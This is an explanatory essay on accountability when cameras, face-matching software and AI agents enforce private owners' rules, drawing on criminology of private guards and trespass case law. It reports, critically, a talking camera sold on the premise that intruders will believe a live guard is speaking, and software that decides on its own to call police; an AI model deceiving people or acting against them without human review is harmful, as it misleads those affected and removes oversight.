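# Accountability when AI systems enforce rules for private owners

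## What does it mean for an AI system to enforce an owner's rules?

Shops, landlords, employers and online platforms set rules for the people who use their premises and services, and they have long paid guards, doormen, supervisors and moderators to enforce them. Software now does some of this work. Cameras compare shoppers' faces with pictures of suspected thieves, programs close accounts, and some security products speak to a stranger in a car park and then call the police. All of this is private enforcement, which means detecting breaches of rules and acting against people on behalf of an owner rather than the state. The owner is the private person or company that controls a place or service and sets its rules, such as a supermarket chain that rents its buildings or the company behind a website.

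Suppose that when a supermarket chain's staff catch someone stealing, the chain bans that person from all its branches for a year. A woman named Ruth comes in for bread. A camera over the door takes her picture, and face-matching software (often called facial recognition) compares it with a watchlist, the stored set of people the chain wants the system to look for. The software scores Ruth as a likely match for a woman who stole two bottles of gin in March, and it sends an alert to a guard's phone. The guard glances at the two pictures, agrees, and tells Ruth to leave. Ruth has never stolen anything, but she goes because people are looking. That evening she tries to find out whom to write to.

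Five things happened, or should have:

1. Someone wrote a rule. A manager at head office settled that theft earns a ban, that the ban lasts a year and that it covers every branch.
2. A system detected a possible breach, by matching Ruth's face.
3. Something decided. Here it was the guard, who took the match to be right and chose to enforce the ban.
4. Something acted. The guard again, in person.
5. Ruth may contest, if she can find someone who will listen.

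Keeping these apart matters because each can fail while the others work. Ruth's trouble began in detection, with a false match (an alert that mistakes one person for another). A more careful guard would have caught the error. A guard with some discretion (the freedom to overlook a breach or choose a milder response) might have let even the real thief buy her bread. A perfect camera would not help a shopper who thinks a year's ban is too harsh.

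The place matters too. *Private security and the policing of quasi-public space* (2003) uses the term quasi-public space for privately owned places that are freely open to the public, such as shopping malls, airports and leisure complexes, where security staff work as the owner's agents. In Western Australia, the owner of such a space sets the rules and the guard enforces them, according to Legal Aid WA's *Powers of security guards and bouncers*. Ruth needed no invitation to enter and may have few other places to buy food, but the chain sets the rules inside.

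### Which steps software performs

People still write the rules, but someone now has to restate them as conditions that a camera or program can detect. Verkada (2026), a security camera maker, offers alerts that go out only when several conditions chosen by the customer hold at once. One of its workplace examples is an alert for a person who crosses a restricted line without wearing a hard hat. That rule is easy to restate as detectable conditions, but a rule against "troublemakers" is not, so a shop that wants to enforce one has to choose which faces to flag.

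In the simplest arrangement, the software only detects. The British supermarket chain Asda piloted live face matching in five Greater Manchester stores, where, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, a match with a previously flagged person instantly alerted security. Staff then had to decide and act, as Ruth's guard did. Landlords can buy a similar service with remote guards. Deep Sentinel's *Multi-family security systems with live camera surveillance* advertises a service for apartment complexes in which a program filters the camera footage, human guards look within 10 seconds, and they call the police within 30. If the vendor's figures are right, a person still decides whether a resident's late visitor is a burglar, but has less than half a minute to do it.

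In Verkada's example of its "AI-powered deterrence", the system confronts someone loitering outside a property after hours. A generated voice tells the person that this is private property. If they stay, the voice mentions their red hoodie and backpack and orders them to leave. After a final warning, the system raises an alarm, and the customer can then have it sound a siren, put a live guard on the speaker, notify staff or dispatch the police. Nothing in the example before the alarm depends on how the person answers, so someone waiting for a lift home would get the same warnings as someone looking for a way in.

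Whether Verkada's product is an AI agent is debatable. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can take actions as well as give answers. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) cites a stricter textbook definition, under which the program should also adapt to change and create goals as well as pursue them. Verkada's system acts over several steps, but the customer configures the sequence in advance, so it is a borderline case.

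A clearer case is SARA, from the American firm Robotic Assistance Devices (RAD). Staff in a security control room ordinarily review footage that a program has picked out, assess it, decide what to do, and then speak to the person or pass the matter to the site's managers or the police. SDM's *RAD Streamlines GSOCs With AI* (2024) describes RAD's launch of SARA to automate these tasks. Some months later, RAD announced that SARA had dispatched police five times within two weeks at a site with a history of illegal dumping. The announcement, in SDM's *County Pilot Validates RAD's AI Technology in Real-World Crime Prevention & Response* (2025), is weak evidence of how well SARA works, because it is RAD's own account and reports "zero incidents" alongside five dispatches in response to incidents. The customer was also a county, not a private owner. But the announcement does show that a company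 has let software decide to call the police and then make the call.

A reviewer for Techlicious tried a home camera from RAD's residential arm that converses with visitors on its own. The reviewer admired it but would not trust AI alone to decide whether to call the police, and preferred a rival service that keeps a human agent involved. That service starts at about $50 a month, compared with $25 for the camera's AI features, so cost may be one reason for owners to drop the human.

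Online, an AI system can act on a decision almost immediately. For example, a marketplace might run a program that scores its sellers for fraud and closes any account above a set score. The account exists only on the company's computers, and closing it means changing a record, so one program can detect, decide and act in the same second. The seller may learn of the rule, the suspicion and the penalty from the same email.

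Neither Verkada's announcement nor RAD's account of the county pilot mentions any way for a person to dispute what happened. Vendors sell to owners, so perhaps readers shouldn't expect their marketing to cover appeals, but then someone else has to provide a way to appeal.

### What accountability requires

People use the word accountability loosely, for openness, good service or a sense of duty. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed defining it narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. His later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality for which we praise an organisation.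 A supermarket chain that means well and trains its guards might have the virtue and still answer to nobody for what happened to Ruth.

Bovens allows the actor to be a person or an organisation, so in Ruth's case the candidates are the guard, the store manager, the chain, and the firm that supplied the matching software. The program is not a candidate because it can neither owe an explanation nor pay a fine. Picking the right candidate takes work, and Olsen, whom *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, puts "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" before any judging. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'* (October 2026) describes a real shopper whom staff ordered out of a Budgens shop for supposedly stealing "loads of meat" a week earlier, though she had not been there for months. It reports a "dizzying lack of clarity" about who is to blame when face matching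 goes wrong. Some products add to the confusion on purpose. Surety Home's *AI Deterrence Overview* promotes a talking camera on the ground that the intruder will think a live guard is speaking, so someone it wrongly warns off may go looking for a guard who does not exist.

The forum is whoever receives the explanation. Bovens's examples include a superior, a journalist, a court and an audit office. Because a superior counts, the definition allows the guard to be fully accountable for removing Ruth while answering only to the chain. The guard may have to report the removal, face awkward questions and risk dismissal, but if the chain is content, the matter is closed. The useful forum for Ruth is one outside the company, such as a court or a data protection regulator. She can ask questions herself, but the only consequence she can impose is to shop elsewhere.

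A poster by the door announcing that cameras are in use does not meet the duty to explain, because Bovens excludes information that an organisation gives to the public at large. A reply that the chain sends as a courtesy does not meet it either, because the chain was free to withhold it. To explain Ruth's removal, the chain would have to say who put the other woman's picture on the watchlist, how close the match was and why the guard agreed with it.

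Judgement needs a forum that can question this account and reach its own view. A complaints desk that can only forward messages and apologise cannot do that. Someone has to be able to compare the two pictures and conclude that the guard was wrong.

Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, since without it an actor is merely supplying information. Sanctions need not follow in every case, and they may be as informal as bad publicity. A body other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman reports and a parliament applies the pressure. A forum might also block or amend the decision. Ruth would probably want that first, to get her face off the list and the ban lifted, and compensation afterwards.

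Bovens was writing about European public bodies, so an owner could object that the account does not apply to a shop. The objection has some force for a house, where a householder owes no reasons to a guest he asks to leave. It has much less force for quasi-public space, where the owner has invited everyone in and a ban can cover every branch of a chain. Accountability in this sense also covers only past conduct, whether the body is public or private. A landlord may usefully consult tenants before installing cameras, but Bovens would class that as participation, and it gives a tenant no remedy if the cameras later make a mistake about them.

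### How private enforcement differs from police use

Police forces use face matching too. In *Two Cameras, Two Rules*, William Page imagines someone walking to a British supermarket past a police van with live facial recognition. The police system scans the walker's face, and the shop's system scans it again at the door. The remedy for an error depends on which system made it.

A private guard has less power than a police officer in some respects. Guards in Western Australia have no greater powers of arrest than any citizen and cannot insist on searching a bag, according to Legal Aid WA. But owners are freer than police to choose whom to look for. British police may use face matching only for law enforcement purposes, such as preventing or prosecuting crime and guarding against threats to public security. Retailers rely on a different legal ground, the prevention and detection of "unlawful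 acts", which Page points out covers civil wrongs as well as crimes. Some users have used face matching to evict people who broke the rules of the premises, and some retailers have disclosed that they process data on "troublemakers".

Most limits on police do not bind private owners. In the United States, constitutional rights restrain state action, meaning conduct attributable to government, which ordinarily does not include a shop ejecting a customer under its own rules. The European Union's AI Act prohibits live biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searches for victims and for suspects of certain crimes. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* explains that the prohibition applies only to that purpose, so a shop that matches faces to protect its own stock falls outside it. Britain is creating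 a similar division. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. The bill behind it would cover law enforcement and limited safeguarding uses in England and Wales, while businesses get a separate code, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

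Private owners are still subject to law. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reports that when a House of Lords committee pressed the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, about shops in July 2026, she said "It's not an unregulated space" and pointed to data protection law. Page, who wants a single standard for police and shops, concedes that holding shops to police purposes would change little for most retailers, since they already justify the cameras by theft and safety. The difference in permitted purposes may therefore affect fairly few owners, but all of them are affected by the difference in legal scrutiny. The leading British judgment on live face matching, from the Court of Appeal in 2020, concerned a police force, and 5 Essex Chambers observed that the private sector had not yet faced the same scrutiny.

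The boundary is also becoming easier to cross. Stan (2026) reported in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* that Facewatch, which supplies a face-matching system to a growing number of British retailers, would soon alert police about four seconds after a flagged shopper walks in. With such alerts, Ruth might have met a police officer at the bread counter because of a list that shops compiled.

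A more accurate camera would have spared Ruth, but the question of whose values the system serves would remain. The chain chose the rule and the penalty, a supplier built the matching program, and the guard had some discretion to be lenient. If an AI agent replaces the guard, that discretion depends on the owner's instructions and the developer's training of the agent. The other question, oversight, is who outside the company can make the owner explain, correct and pay for a mistake.

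## What did research on private guards find?

Long before shops used facial recognition, the University of Toronto criminologists Clifford Shearing and Philip Stenning asked a large Canadian clothing chain about its security. Managers said that their profit margins were thin and that they put considerable resources into preventing losses. But their security department for all of Ontario was one person, whose main job was training. The managers expected every employee to do security work. A sales assistant who pays close attention to a customer sells more clothes and makes theft harder.

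Shearing and Stenning told this story in Canberra in May 1982, in a talk that Rees (1983) published in *Policing and Private Security*. They argued more broadly that owners had taken over much of everyday policing from governments, and that hardly anyone had debated the change. By their count, guards in Canada slightly outnumbered the police by 1975. A decade after the Canberra talk, in a keynote address titled *Private Policing*, Stenning called such ratios a myth that he had helped to spread, because they counted guards broadly and police narrowly, and left out the growing share of the work that equipment did. The argument about owners does not depend on the ratio.

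### Why owners took over policing

Shearing and Stenning (1981), in *Modern Private Security*, traced the change to the growing share of public life that took place on mass private property, meaning large privately owned places that the public uses every day, such as malls and housing complexes. One such complex in Toronto had about 600 shops. The police generally treated these places as outside their regular beat, and the owners could afford guards.

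The owners also had a reason to pay for guards. If one shop on an ordinary street hires a guard, the guard also protects the competitors next door, who pay nothing. Every shop would therefore rather wait for another to pay, and the job falls to the state. A mall has a single owner, who can charge all the shops for the guards. Shearing (1992), in *The Relation between Public and Private Policing*, used this free-rider problem to argue that governments' shortage of money was not the only reason owners had stepped in.

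Police, lawyers and guards all told the two researchers that a guard has no more powers than any other citizen. But the researchers then watched guards search bags at random and question employees who risked their jobs by not answering. They concluded that guards could do this because they act for the owner and so can use the owner's power to exclude, the legal right to refuse entry or order someone to leave. An owner could turn away almost anyone or make a bag search a condition of entry, normally without having to give a reason. The Canberra talk calls it ironic that mall owners were using these powers to look into the public's shopping bags, when the law had given owners the powers so that people could have privacy at home.

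Owners also wanted to minimize their total losses, including the cost of responding, rather than find and punish offenders as police and courts do. A plant near Toronto was losing so many portable power tools that its managers considered calling the police. But an investigation would take up staff time, might lose the plant workers it had paid to train, and would probably stop the thefts only for a while. The managers instead opened a library where employees could borrow tools for evenings and weekends, which solved the problem.

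The same reasoning can make private enforcement more intrusive. Guards on night patrol left notes for office workers who had forgotten to lock a filing cabinet, sent a copy to the supervisor and kept a record. Even absenteeism could become a security matter, because it reduces profits. An owner can be lenient or strict without considering what the person deserves. If a supermarket chain reasoned this way about Ruth, the shopper whom its cameras mistook for a thief, it would compare the cost of stolen gin with the cost of losing a customer, and her innocence would matter only if it changed one of those costs.

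### The barefoot child at Disney World

*From the Panopticon to Disney World* (Shearing and Stenning, 1984) described how Disney World treats its visitors. The paper presented the park as an example of a newer and more pleasant kind of control than the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which an unseen guard could watch any inmate.

In the car park at Disney World, smiling staff direct each driver to a space and remind them to lock the car. A train takes visitors to a monorail, where attendants sort them into pens that each hold enough people for one compartment, keeping families together. A gate keeps everyone from the platform edge until the arriving passengers have got off on the other side. Further in, decorative pools and flower beds steer people towards some places and away from others. Visitors can reach many of the exhibits at the Epcot Center only in vehicles that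 keep them inside once the ride starts moving.

Hardly anyone minds, because most of these arrangements help the visitor. Families like to stay together, for example, and when they do, parents are there to control the children. The company keeps order for profit, but Shearing and Stenning argue that it seldom has to use force because people cooperate with rules that seem to be for their own good.

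Then Shearing's daughter got a blister on her heel and took off her shoes. Within ten yards, a guard dressed as a Bahamian police officer, in a white helmet and gloves, came up and told them that Disney did not permit walking barefoot, "for the safety of visitors". Shearing answered that this visitor would be safer without shoes, at least on the walkways. The guard said that Disney determined what was safe on its property, and that he would have to escort them out if they did not comply. The girl decided to put up with the pain in her heel rather than leave.

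The guard had given the kind of reason that visitors normally accept. When it didn't fit the case, he did not reconsider the rule, and Shearing had nobody else to raise the point with. The guard did not have to mention arrest, because the threat of losing the rest of the day was enough. Shearing and Stenning (1983), in *Private Security*, describe this as typical of private security, which threatens to withhold whatever the organisation controls. The threat is stronger when people badly need what they could lose. A family can live without Disney World, but Stenning points out in his keynote that the people who employ guards can also deny others housing, jobs and bank loans.

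The Disney study is thin evidence. It is an essay based on visits, and it doesn't count how often guards stepped in or test its claim that the system is "extraordinarily effective". The only support given for that claim is an appeal to anyone who has been there. The study does show that such control is possible, and what happens when a visitor has a good reason to disobey. The sociologist Stanley Cohen, whom Shearing quotes, took the study as a warning to people who, like him, hoped to see social control move from the state to communities. Control at Disney World had moved away from the state, and the result was authoritarian.

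### Whom guards removed

Researchers who spent time with guards found places that ran less smoothly. Mark Button studied two English sites, a shopping and leisure complex and a large factory, to which he gave the invented names "Pleasure Southquay" and "Armed Industries". His earlier paper on a leisure and retail complex, *Private security and the policing of quasi-public space*, drew on structured interviews with 29 guards and more than 50 hours of observation. It reported that the public often abused guards verbally and physically.

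Button reports in *Policing Private Space* that most of the control at both sites happened before any guard spoke. Southquay's brochures showed yachts, designer shops and outdoor dining, an image that would discourage many people on the neighbouring council estate from considering a visit. The sight of a guard was often enough to make people comply. Teenagers got off their bikes, and factory workers held up their passes automatically. Guards confronted people only as a last resort, and usually in stages. They asked a question, then made a request, then threatened to call a manager or the police. If that failed, some guards used force, while others would not and called the manager or the police instead.

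Button's first stage leaves almost no trace. Nobody at Southquay had to eject the neighbours who stayed at home, so a count of removals would not include them, and they had no decision to appeal.

*Public Perceptions of Private Security in Shopping Malls* (Kim, Button and Lee, 2018) gives the clearest figures on guards' powers. The researchers observed a British mall and a South Korean one for 100 hours each and asked 15 British and 24 Korean guards structured questions. Thirteen of the British guards and four of the Koreans said they knew their power to remove someone from the property very well. Ten British guards and eight Koreans removed someone at least once a shift, and thirteen British guards and nine Koreans detained someone at least weekly. The samples are small, the guards rated their own knowledge, and the British mall had much more drunkenness at night. Still, removing people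 was routine work for these guards, and detaining people was also routine for the British ones.

The people the guards describe removing were mostly drunk or aggressive. One British guard went after a man who had pushed his girlfriend across a nightclub dance floor, and arrested him when he turned violent. A Korean guard spoke of restraining homeless people who were loud or smelled very bad, and mentioned the children who visit the mall. This fits Shearing and Stenning's argument, since a bad smell is not a crime but can put off customers. Kim and colleagues also found that the public had a generally good opinion of the guards, but they surveyed 100 customers at each mall, a sample unlikely to include homeless people whom the guards had just removed.

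Alison Wakefield's *Selling Security* (2003) examined guards at a cultural centre, a shopping centre, and a retail and leisure complex. Her later article, *Private policing*, draws on three ethnographic case studies. It concludes that the structures guards work within determine the character of their work, and that these structures differ vastly from those of the police.

Those structures include bad jobs. Button's guards worked long hours for poor pay, with few breaks and in all weathers, and many wanted to be "somewhere else or doing anything else". Some guards at the factory chose vehicles that were easy to search, without suspecting the drivers of anything. The owner Shearing and Stenning describe calculates his losses precisely, but he has to rely on people who may not care about them.

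The fieldwork also helps assess an objection to the mass private property thesis. In *Urban change and policing*, Trevor Jones and Tim Newburn (1999) complained that European scholars were using a North American theory to explain the growth of private policing, although Western Europe's law, society and economy are different and there was little European data to test the theory on. Their own research in Britain had found important contrasts. Stenning later helped revise the thesis in *Policing Communal Spaces* (Kempa, Stenning and Wood, 2004), which reviewed studies from around the world and proposed a "reconfiguration" of the hypothesis. The European objection seems strong against the thesis's explanation of why private policing grew. It seems weaker against the account of how owners police their property, which Southquay fits well. But the differences between the British and Korean guards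 suggest that similar malls can be guarded quite differently.

### Whom guards answer to

*The Paradox of Private Policing* (Joh, 2004) describes a case from Disney World that an American appeals court considered in 1977. After a clerk reported counterfeit fifty-dollar bills, two Disney guards detained three men, found nine more bills in a book that one of the men handed over, and stood the men behind a one-way mirror for shop employees to identify. One of them, Thomas Francoeur, argued that the guards had violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures by government. The court disagreed because nobody could enter the amusement park without the owner's consent.

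Twenty years later, the parents of Rob Sipkema, who died in a crash after Disney guards chased him at high speed, asked for the guards' operations manual under Florida's public records law. The courts refused this request too, and one judge wrote that the guards provided a night watchman's services and did not enforce the law. Getting an explanation is the first step in Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, and the parents failed at that step.

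Joh argues that these rulings misdescribe what private guards do. In 1998 and 2000 she observed "T Company", whose protection department of 160 people policed six city blocks, 19 high-rise buildings and an outdoor plaza in the north-eastern United States. The guards watched about 300 cameras, kept logbooks of people entering at night and stored electronic records of employees' movements. They could find out where someone had been on a given day more easily than the police could. Constitutional limits on searches and questioning hardly applied to them, and state regulation was minimal.

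Sklansky (1999) explains in *The Private Police* that a guard who questions a suspect need not give the warnings that police must give, and that courts will almost always admit what a private search turns up. The main limits on guards come from the ordinary law of assault, trespass and false imprisonment. A police officer who makes a reasonable mistake over an arrest is generally immune from being sued, but a guard typically is not. Still, Sklansky expects a guard who acted reasonably to pay little, and someone who wins a constitutional claim against the police can recover lawyers' fees as well as damages.

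In a keynote that predates both articles, Stenning called it a myth that private guards are unaccountable. He argued that police answer to many official bodies, but that there was little good evidence those bodies worked. Guards face competition, pressure from consumers and unions, and the risk of a lawsuit, which may do more to hold them accountable than people think.

The Canberra talk describes several checks on private guards. A client could switch to another guard company. Canadian unions negotiated agreements that set out when guards could search a worker's locker or car. A clothes shop that spied on its changing rooms would lose customers. Licensing bodies could withdraw a licence, although most had too few staff to do much more than issue them. The best example is the effort to disarm American guards, 40% of whom routinely carried firearms at the start of the 1970s. Security firms,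 their clients and their insurers began pushing for this after courts awarded huge damages for deaths and injuries. Shearing and Stenning guessed that the share might have fallen to 20 or 25% by 1982.

Even if they guessed right, the example shows that harm must be severe before an insurer cares. An insurer cares about a shooting because the victim's family may win a large sum. Ruth, if she could find a lawyer, would be asking for much less. The client is the owner, who may have wanted her out. Shearing and Stenning themselves told the Canberra audience that accountability looked "ad hoc, sporadic and uneven". Few people knew their rights, firms settled disputes before a court could rule, and contracts let guard companies, clients and insurers blame one another. Stenning is right that guards answer to somebody, but when a guard wrongly removes someone, most of these bodies are on the other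 side of the dispute or have no reason to hear about it.

The criminologist Ian Loader and his co-authors ask how security sold on a market could serve the public. Stenning saw real risks in privatisation, including that profit would override the public interest and that the rich would get better protection than the poor, but he did not think these were decisive reasons against it. He wanted more public discussion, and standards that everyone affected would help to write. The Canberra talk suggests that large buyers can help raise standards. Private clients competed with one another and seldom cooperated on standards, but the American and Canadian governments had some success when they wrote requirements for training and supervision into their own guard contracts. This does not help people who cannot buy security at all, and Sklansky asks whether the state owes every citizen minimally adequate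 policing.

### What changes when the guard is a machine

None of these researchers compared guards with AI systems, so what follows is inference. Much of what they found did not depend on the guard being human. At Disney World, recorded voices and robots in human form already gave many of the directions, which let the company control the wording and tone, and a flower bed can steer people without any staff. The owner has the power to exclude people and to choose rules that suit the business, whether a person or a machine enforces them. An owner can threaten someone with the loss of a job or a home through an automated gate as well as through a guard. American courts left Disney's guards alone for reasons that concerned the place and its owner, and those reasons would apply equally to a machine there. The unions in the Canberra talk could also keep bargaining if machines did the searches,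 because they represented the workers who were searched.

Guards were sometimes lenient in ways that a machine might not be. One guard at the British mall said that people he had removed sometimes came back three or four times before he and his colleagues detained them and called the police. An owner could program a machine to be equally patient, but might not. Boredom also protected people, though haphazardly. The factory guard who searched only the easy vehicles was unfair to their drivers but let everyone else through unsearched. A scanner could check every vehicle, which would be fairer but far more intrusive. When a guard at Southquay declined to use force and rang a manager, a second person considered the case. A machine will stop and refer a case to a person only if someone designs it to.

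Shearing also had someone to argue with. Arguing did not help him, so having a human enforcer is not enough for accountability. But he knew at once what the rule was, who was enforcing it and on whose behalf, while Ruth had to work that out at home.

Shearing and Stenning stressed that Disney's kind of control needed no knowledge of the individual. The guard never had to learn the girl's name, and once her shoes were back on she was a visitor like any other. This finding doesn't hold for control that relies on a good guard's memory or a face-matching system. If the park kept a watchlist, she could be stopped at the gate the following summer.

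## What gives owners the power to exclude people, and what limits it?

The power to exclude comes from the law of trespass. The guards Shearing and Stenning described relied on this power, which works in much the same way whether a person or a machine tells someone to leave.

### Permission and trespass

English courts presume that the owner of a shop, theatre or restaurant has given the public permission to enter for lawful purposes, even if nobody has said so. They presume the same about the path to a front door, so a postman may walk up it. The owner can withdraw this permission at will and does not have to justify the decision or act reasonably, according to the account of English law in the European Court of Human Rights' *Appleby and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003). A visitor who then refuses to leave is trespassing, which in England is usually a civil wrong. The owner can use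 reasonable force to remove the visitor or ask a court for an order to keep them out. Many American states make it a crime to stay after a warning, so the owner can call the police.

The guard who ordered Ruth out of the supermarket needed no power of his own, because he was announcing the chain's decision. A machine that the owner has authorised doesn't need any either. The owner can use a loudspeaker to tell a visitor that their permission to stay has ended, or a gate that stays shut to refuse them permission to enter.

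This makes a mistaken ban hard to challenge. Because the chain needs no reason to exclude Ruth, proving that she never stole any gin would not invalidate the ban.

The leading English case is *CIN Properties v. Rawlins* (1995). The company that owned a shopping centre in Wellingborough barred some young men whose behaviour it considered a nuisance, and the Court of Appeal upheld its right to do so. The men's lawyers relied on a dissent by the Canadian judge Bora Laskin, who thought shoppers in a mall were "privileged visitors" and could lose the privilege only by misbehaving or breaking the law. Lord Phillips accepted that courts may have to adapt the law to new social facts, but he thought Parliament had already done so here by letting councils and owners agree to turn a centre's walkways into public rights of way. The local council had made no such agreement.

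Laskin's view has had some success in the United States. In *Uston v. Resorts International* (1982), New Jersey's highest court held that a casino open to the public could not exclude people unreasonably, though it acknowledged that most states imposed no such duty.

### The American shopping mall cases

Americans who wanted to speak on private property also brought claims under the federal Constitution. These claims were difficult because a speaker ejected by a private owner must first show that the owner's conduct counts as the government's, a requirement known as state action.

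In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court limited a company's power to exclude people from a town it owned. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned all of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, including the homes, streets and sewers, and it paid the deputy sheriff who policed the town. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature near the post office when she learned that she needed the company's permission and would not get it. She refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and an Alabama court convicted her of staying on private premises after a warning. The Supreme Court's majority reversed the conviction. Justice Hugo Black wrote that "ownership does not always mean absolute dominion" and argued that owners lose some control over their property as they open it to the public for their own advantage.

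Black also stressed that Chickasaw worked like any other town. Malls are open to the public too, but nobody lives in them, so courts in later cases had to decide whether public access alone was enough to limit an owner's power to exclude people.

The U.S. Supreme Court at first treated a shopping mall like a company town. In *Amalgamated Food Employees v. Logan Valley Plaza* (1968), union members had picketed a non-union supermarket in a mall near Altoona, Pennsylvania, and the state's courts had ordered them off the property. The Supreme Court ruled for the picketers because it considered the mall the "functional equivalent" of the business district in Chickasaw, the Alabama company town in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). Justice Black, who had written the *Marsh* opinion, disagreed with applying it to the mall, which he pointed out had no homes, sewage plant or post office.

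In November 1968, Donald Tanner and several others handed out notices in the Lloyd Center, a 50-acre mall in Portland, Oregon, for a meeting to protest the draft and the Vietnam War, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Lloyd Corporation, Ltd. v. Tanner*. Guards told them to leave, and they went to avoid arrest. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled for the owner. The majority now read *Marsh* as a case about a company that had taken on "the full spectrum of municipal powers", which a mall does not do merely by letting shoppers in. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the Lloyd Center was more like a town than Logan Valley had been. The city had given the mall's guards full police powers, although the owner hired, paid and controlled them.

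The last of these cases began when striking warehouse workers picketed their employer's shoe shop inside a mall in suburban Atlanta. The mall's manager twice threatened them with arrest. In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court declared that *Logan Valley* was no longer good law after *Lloyd*. The majority reasoned that if a mall were equivalent to a town, the First Amendment would forbid it to favour some messages over others. Tanner had no First Amendment right to hand out leaflets about Vietnam in a mall, so the strikers had none to picket there about their pay. They were left with only whatever protection federal labour law gave them.

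The company-town exception shrank because the Court came to require that a company replace local government, which hardly any company does. The Court was reasonably worried that a rule based on openness would reach too far, since every café is open to the public. But the narrow rule affects more than speech. The constitutional guarantee of due process also applies only to state action, so a shopper can't use it to demand notice and a hearing before a private owner bans them.

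This is somewhat odd, because a ban ultimately depends on police and courts to enforce it. In *Marsh*, the state had convicted someone, and the Court reversed the conviction. But if enforcing trespass law were always enough to make the Constitution apply, it would also bind a householder who called the police about an abusive guest, and the Court has not gone that far.

States can give visitors more rights than the federal Constitution does. A guard at the PruneYard mall in Campbell, California, told high-school students to leave after they set up a table to collect signatures against a United Nations resolution on Zionism. California's Supreme Court held that the state constitution protected the students. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court found that this ruling did not unconstitutionally take the owner's property. But in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*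 (2021), it held that California could not give union organisers access to farms without compensating the farmers. It distinguished the PruneYard because that mall was already open to the public.

Few states have followed California. Courts in Connecticut, Michigan, Pennsylvania and several other states refused to apply their states' free speech provisions to malls. New Jersey's highest court required large regional malls to admit leafleters, subject to reasonable restrictions. A Colorado court treated a mall as a state actor because public authorities had helped pay for it and government agencies were active in its common areas. Even in California, *PruneYard* would help Ruth collect signatures in a mall but would not give her a right to buy bread there.

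### Europe and South Africa

European human rights law has no American-style state action requirement. A government may have a positive obligation to protect people's rights against private parties, including owners.

Eileen Appleby tried to use this rule. The town centre of Washington, in the north-east of England, is a shopping mall called the Galleries. A government-created corporation built it and later sold it to a private company, Postel. In 1998 Appleby set up stands at the entrance to collect signatures against a plan to build on a local playing field, and Postel's guards stopped her. The manager wrote that the owner took a stance of "strict neutrality" on political and religious issues. The council whose planning decision Appleby was opposing later used the Galleries for its own consultation.

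The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Appleby's group by six votes to one, holding that freedom of expression does not include a free choice of where to exercise it. The campaigners could still leaflet on public paths, knock on doors and write to newspapers, and they had gathered 3,200 letters of support. But the judges did not rule out that a state might have a duty to regulate owners where exclusion prevented "any effective exercise" of a right or destroyed its essence, and gave the example of a corporate town like Chickasaw.

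This exception is narrow, because having an alternative, even a worse one, was enough to defeat Appleby's claim. It also protects only rights in the European Convention, which does not list shopping for food. The dissenting judge, Rait Maruste, argued that public authorities could not use privatisation to avoid their responsibility for rights, and that an owner's unrestricted right to eject people was out of date.

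A South African court gave much more protection to people an owner wanted to exclude. Dhliwayo's *Reflecting on Landowners' Right to Exclude and Non-Owners' Access to Quasi-Public Property* discusses a 2004 case about the Victoria and Alfred Waterfront in Cape Town, a shopping complex with a harbour, flats, a police station and a post office. The owners asked for a permanent ban on two people who, according to the evidence, had harassed, threatened and assaulted staff and visitors. The court refused and instead ordered the two to stop specified kinds of behaviour. It held that owners of premises open to the public could not permanently exclude someone for being a nuisance unless the owners had no other way to achieve a lawful goal, such as protecting customers.

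So someone in Cape Town kept access despite a record of violence, while Ruth lost hers in England though she had done nothing. The judge relied partly on the constitutional rights to freedom of movement and to life, and he took the right to life to include making a living by begging. The precedent is limited, however. A single High Court decided it, and Dhliwayo knows of no similar South African case since. The judge also thought the Waterfront had practically become a suburb and distinguished it from ordinary shops and restaurants, so a supermarket could probably still ban anyone it liked.

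### Limits on ordinary owners

Other laws restrict owners whether or not their property resembles a town. Discrimination law forbids owners from excluding people for particular reasons. Lord Phillips made his ruling in *Rawlins* subject to the Race Relations Act, and Britain's Equality Act 2010 now also covers characteristics such as sex, disability and religion. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial and religious discrimination in hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, and many states have broader laws.

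Anti-discrimination laws are hard to use against an owner who need not give a reason. In *Losing Control*, Pfeffer (2006) imagines a mall guard who picks out three young men on camera, perhaps because of their ethnicity or clothes. He demands identification, finds that one of them was arrested for shoplifting two years earlier, and ejects all three. If race was the reason, the men would have to find evidence of it, while the owner could point to the arrest or say nothing. A dress code can also affect mainly young Black men without mentioning race. Pfeffer cites a report that security staff at a St. Louis mall asked the rapper Nelly to leave because he was wearing a do-rag, which the mall's dress code classed as gang-related.

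A tenant is better protected than a shopper, because a lease gives a right to occupy the home and the landlord cannot cancel it at will. In England and most American states a landlord has to go to court to evict a tenant, so reprogramming the front door to keep a tenant out would be unlawful. Customers who have paid also have some protection. A gym that expels a member may owe a refund, and under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 a court can refuse to enforce an unfair term. The Act's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a business end a contract at its discretion when the customer cannot. Ruth had only walked in, so she had no contract to rely on.

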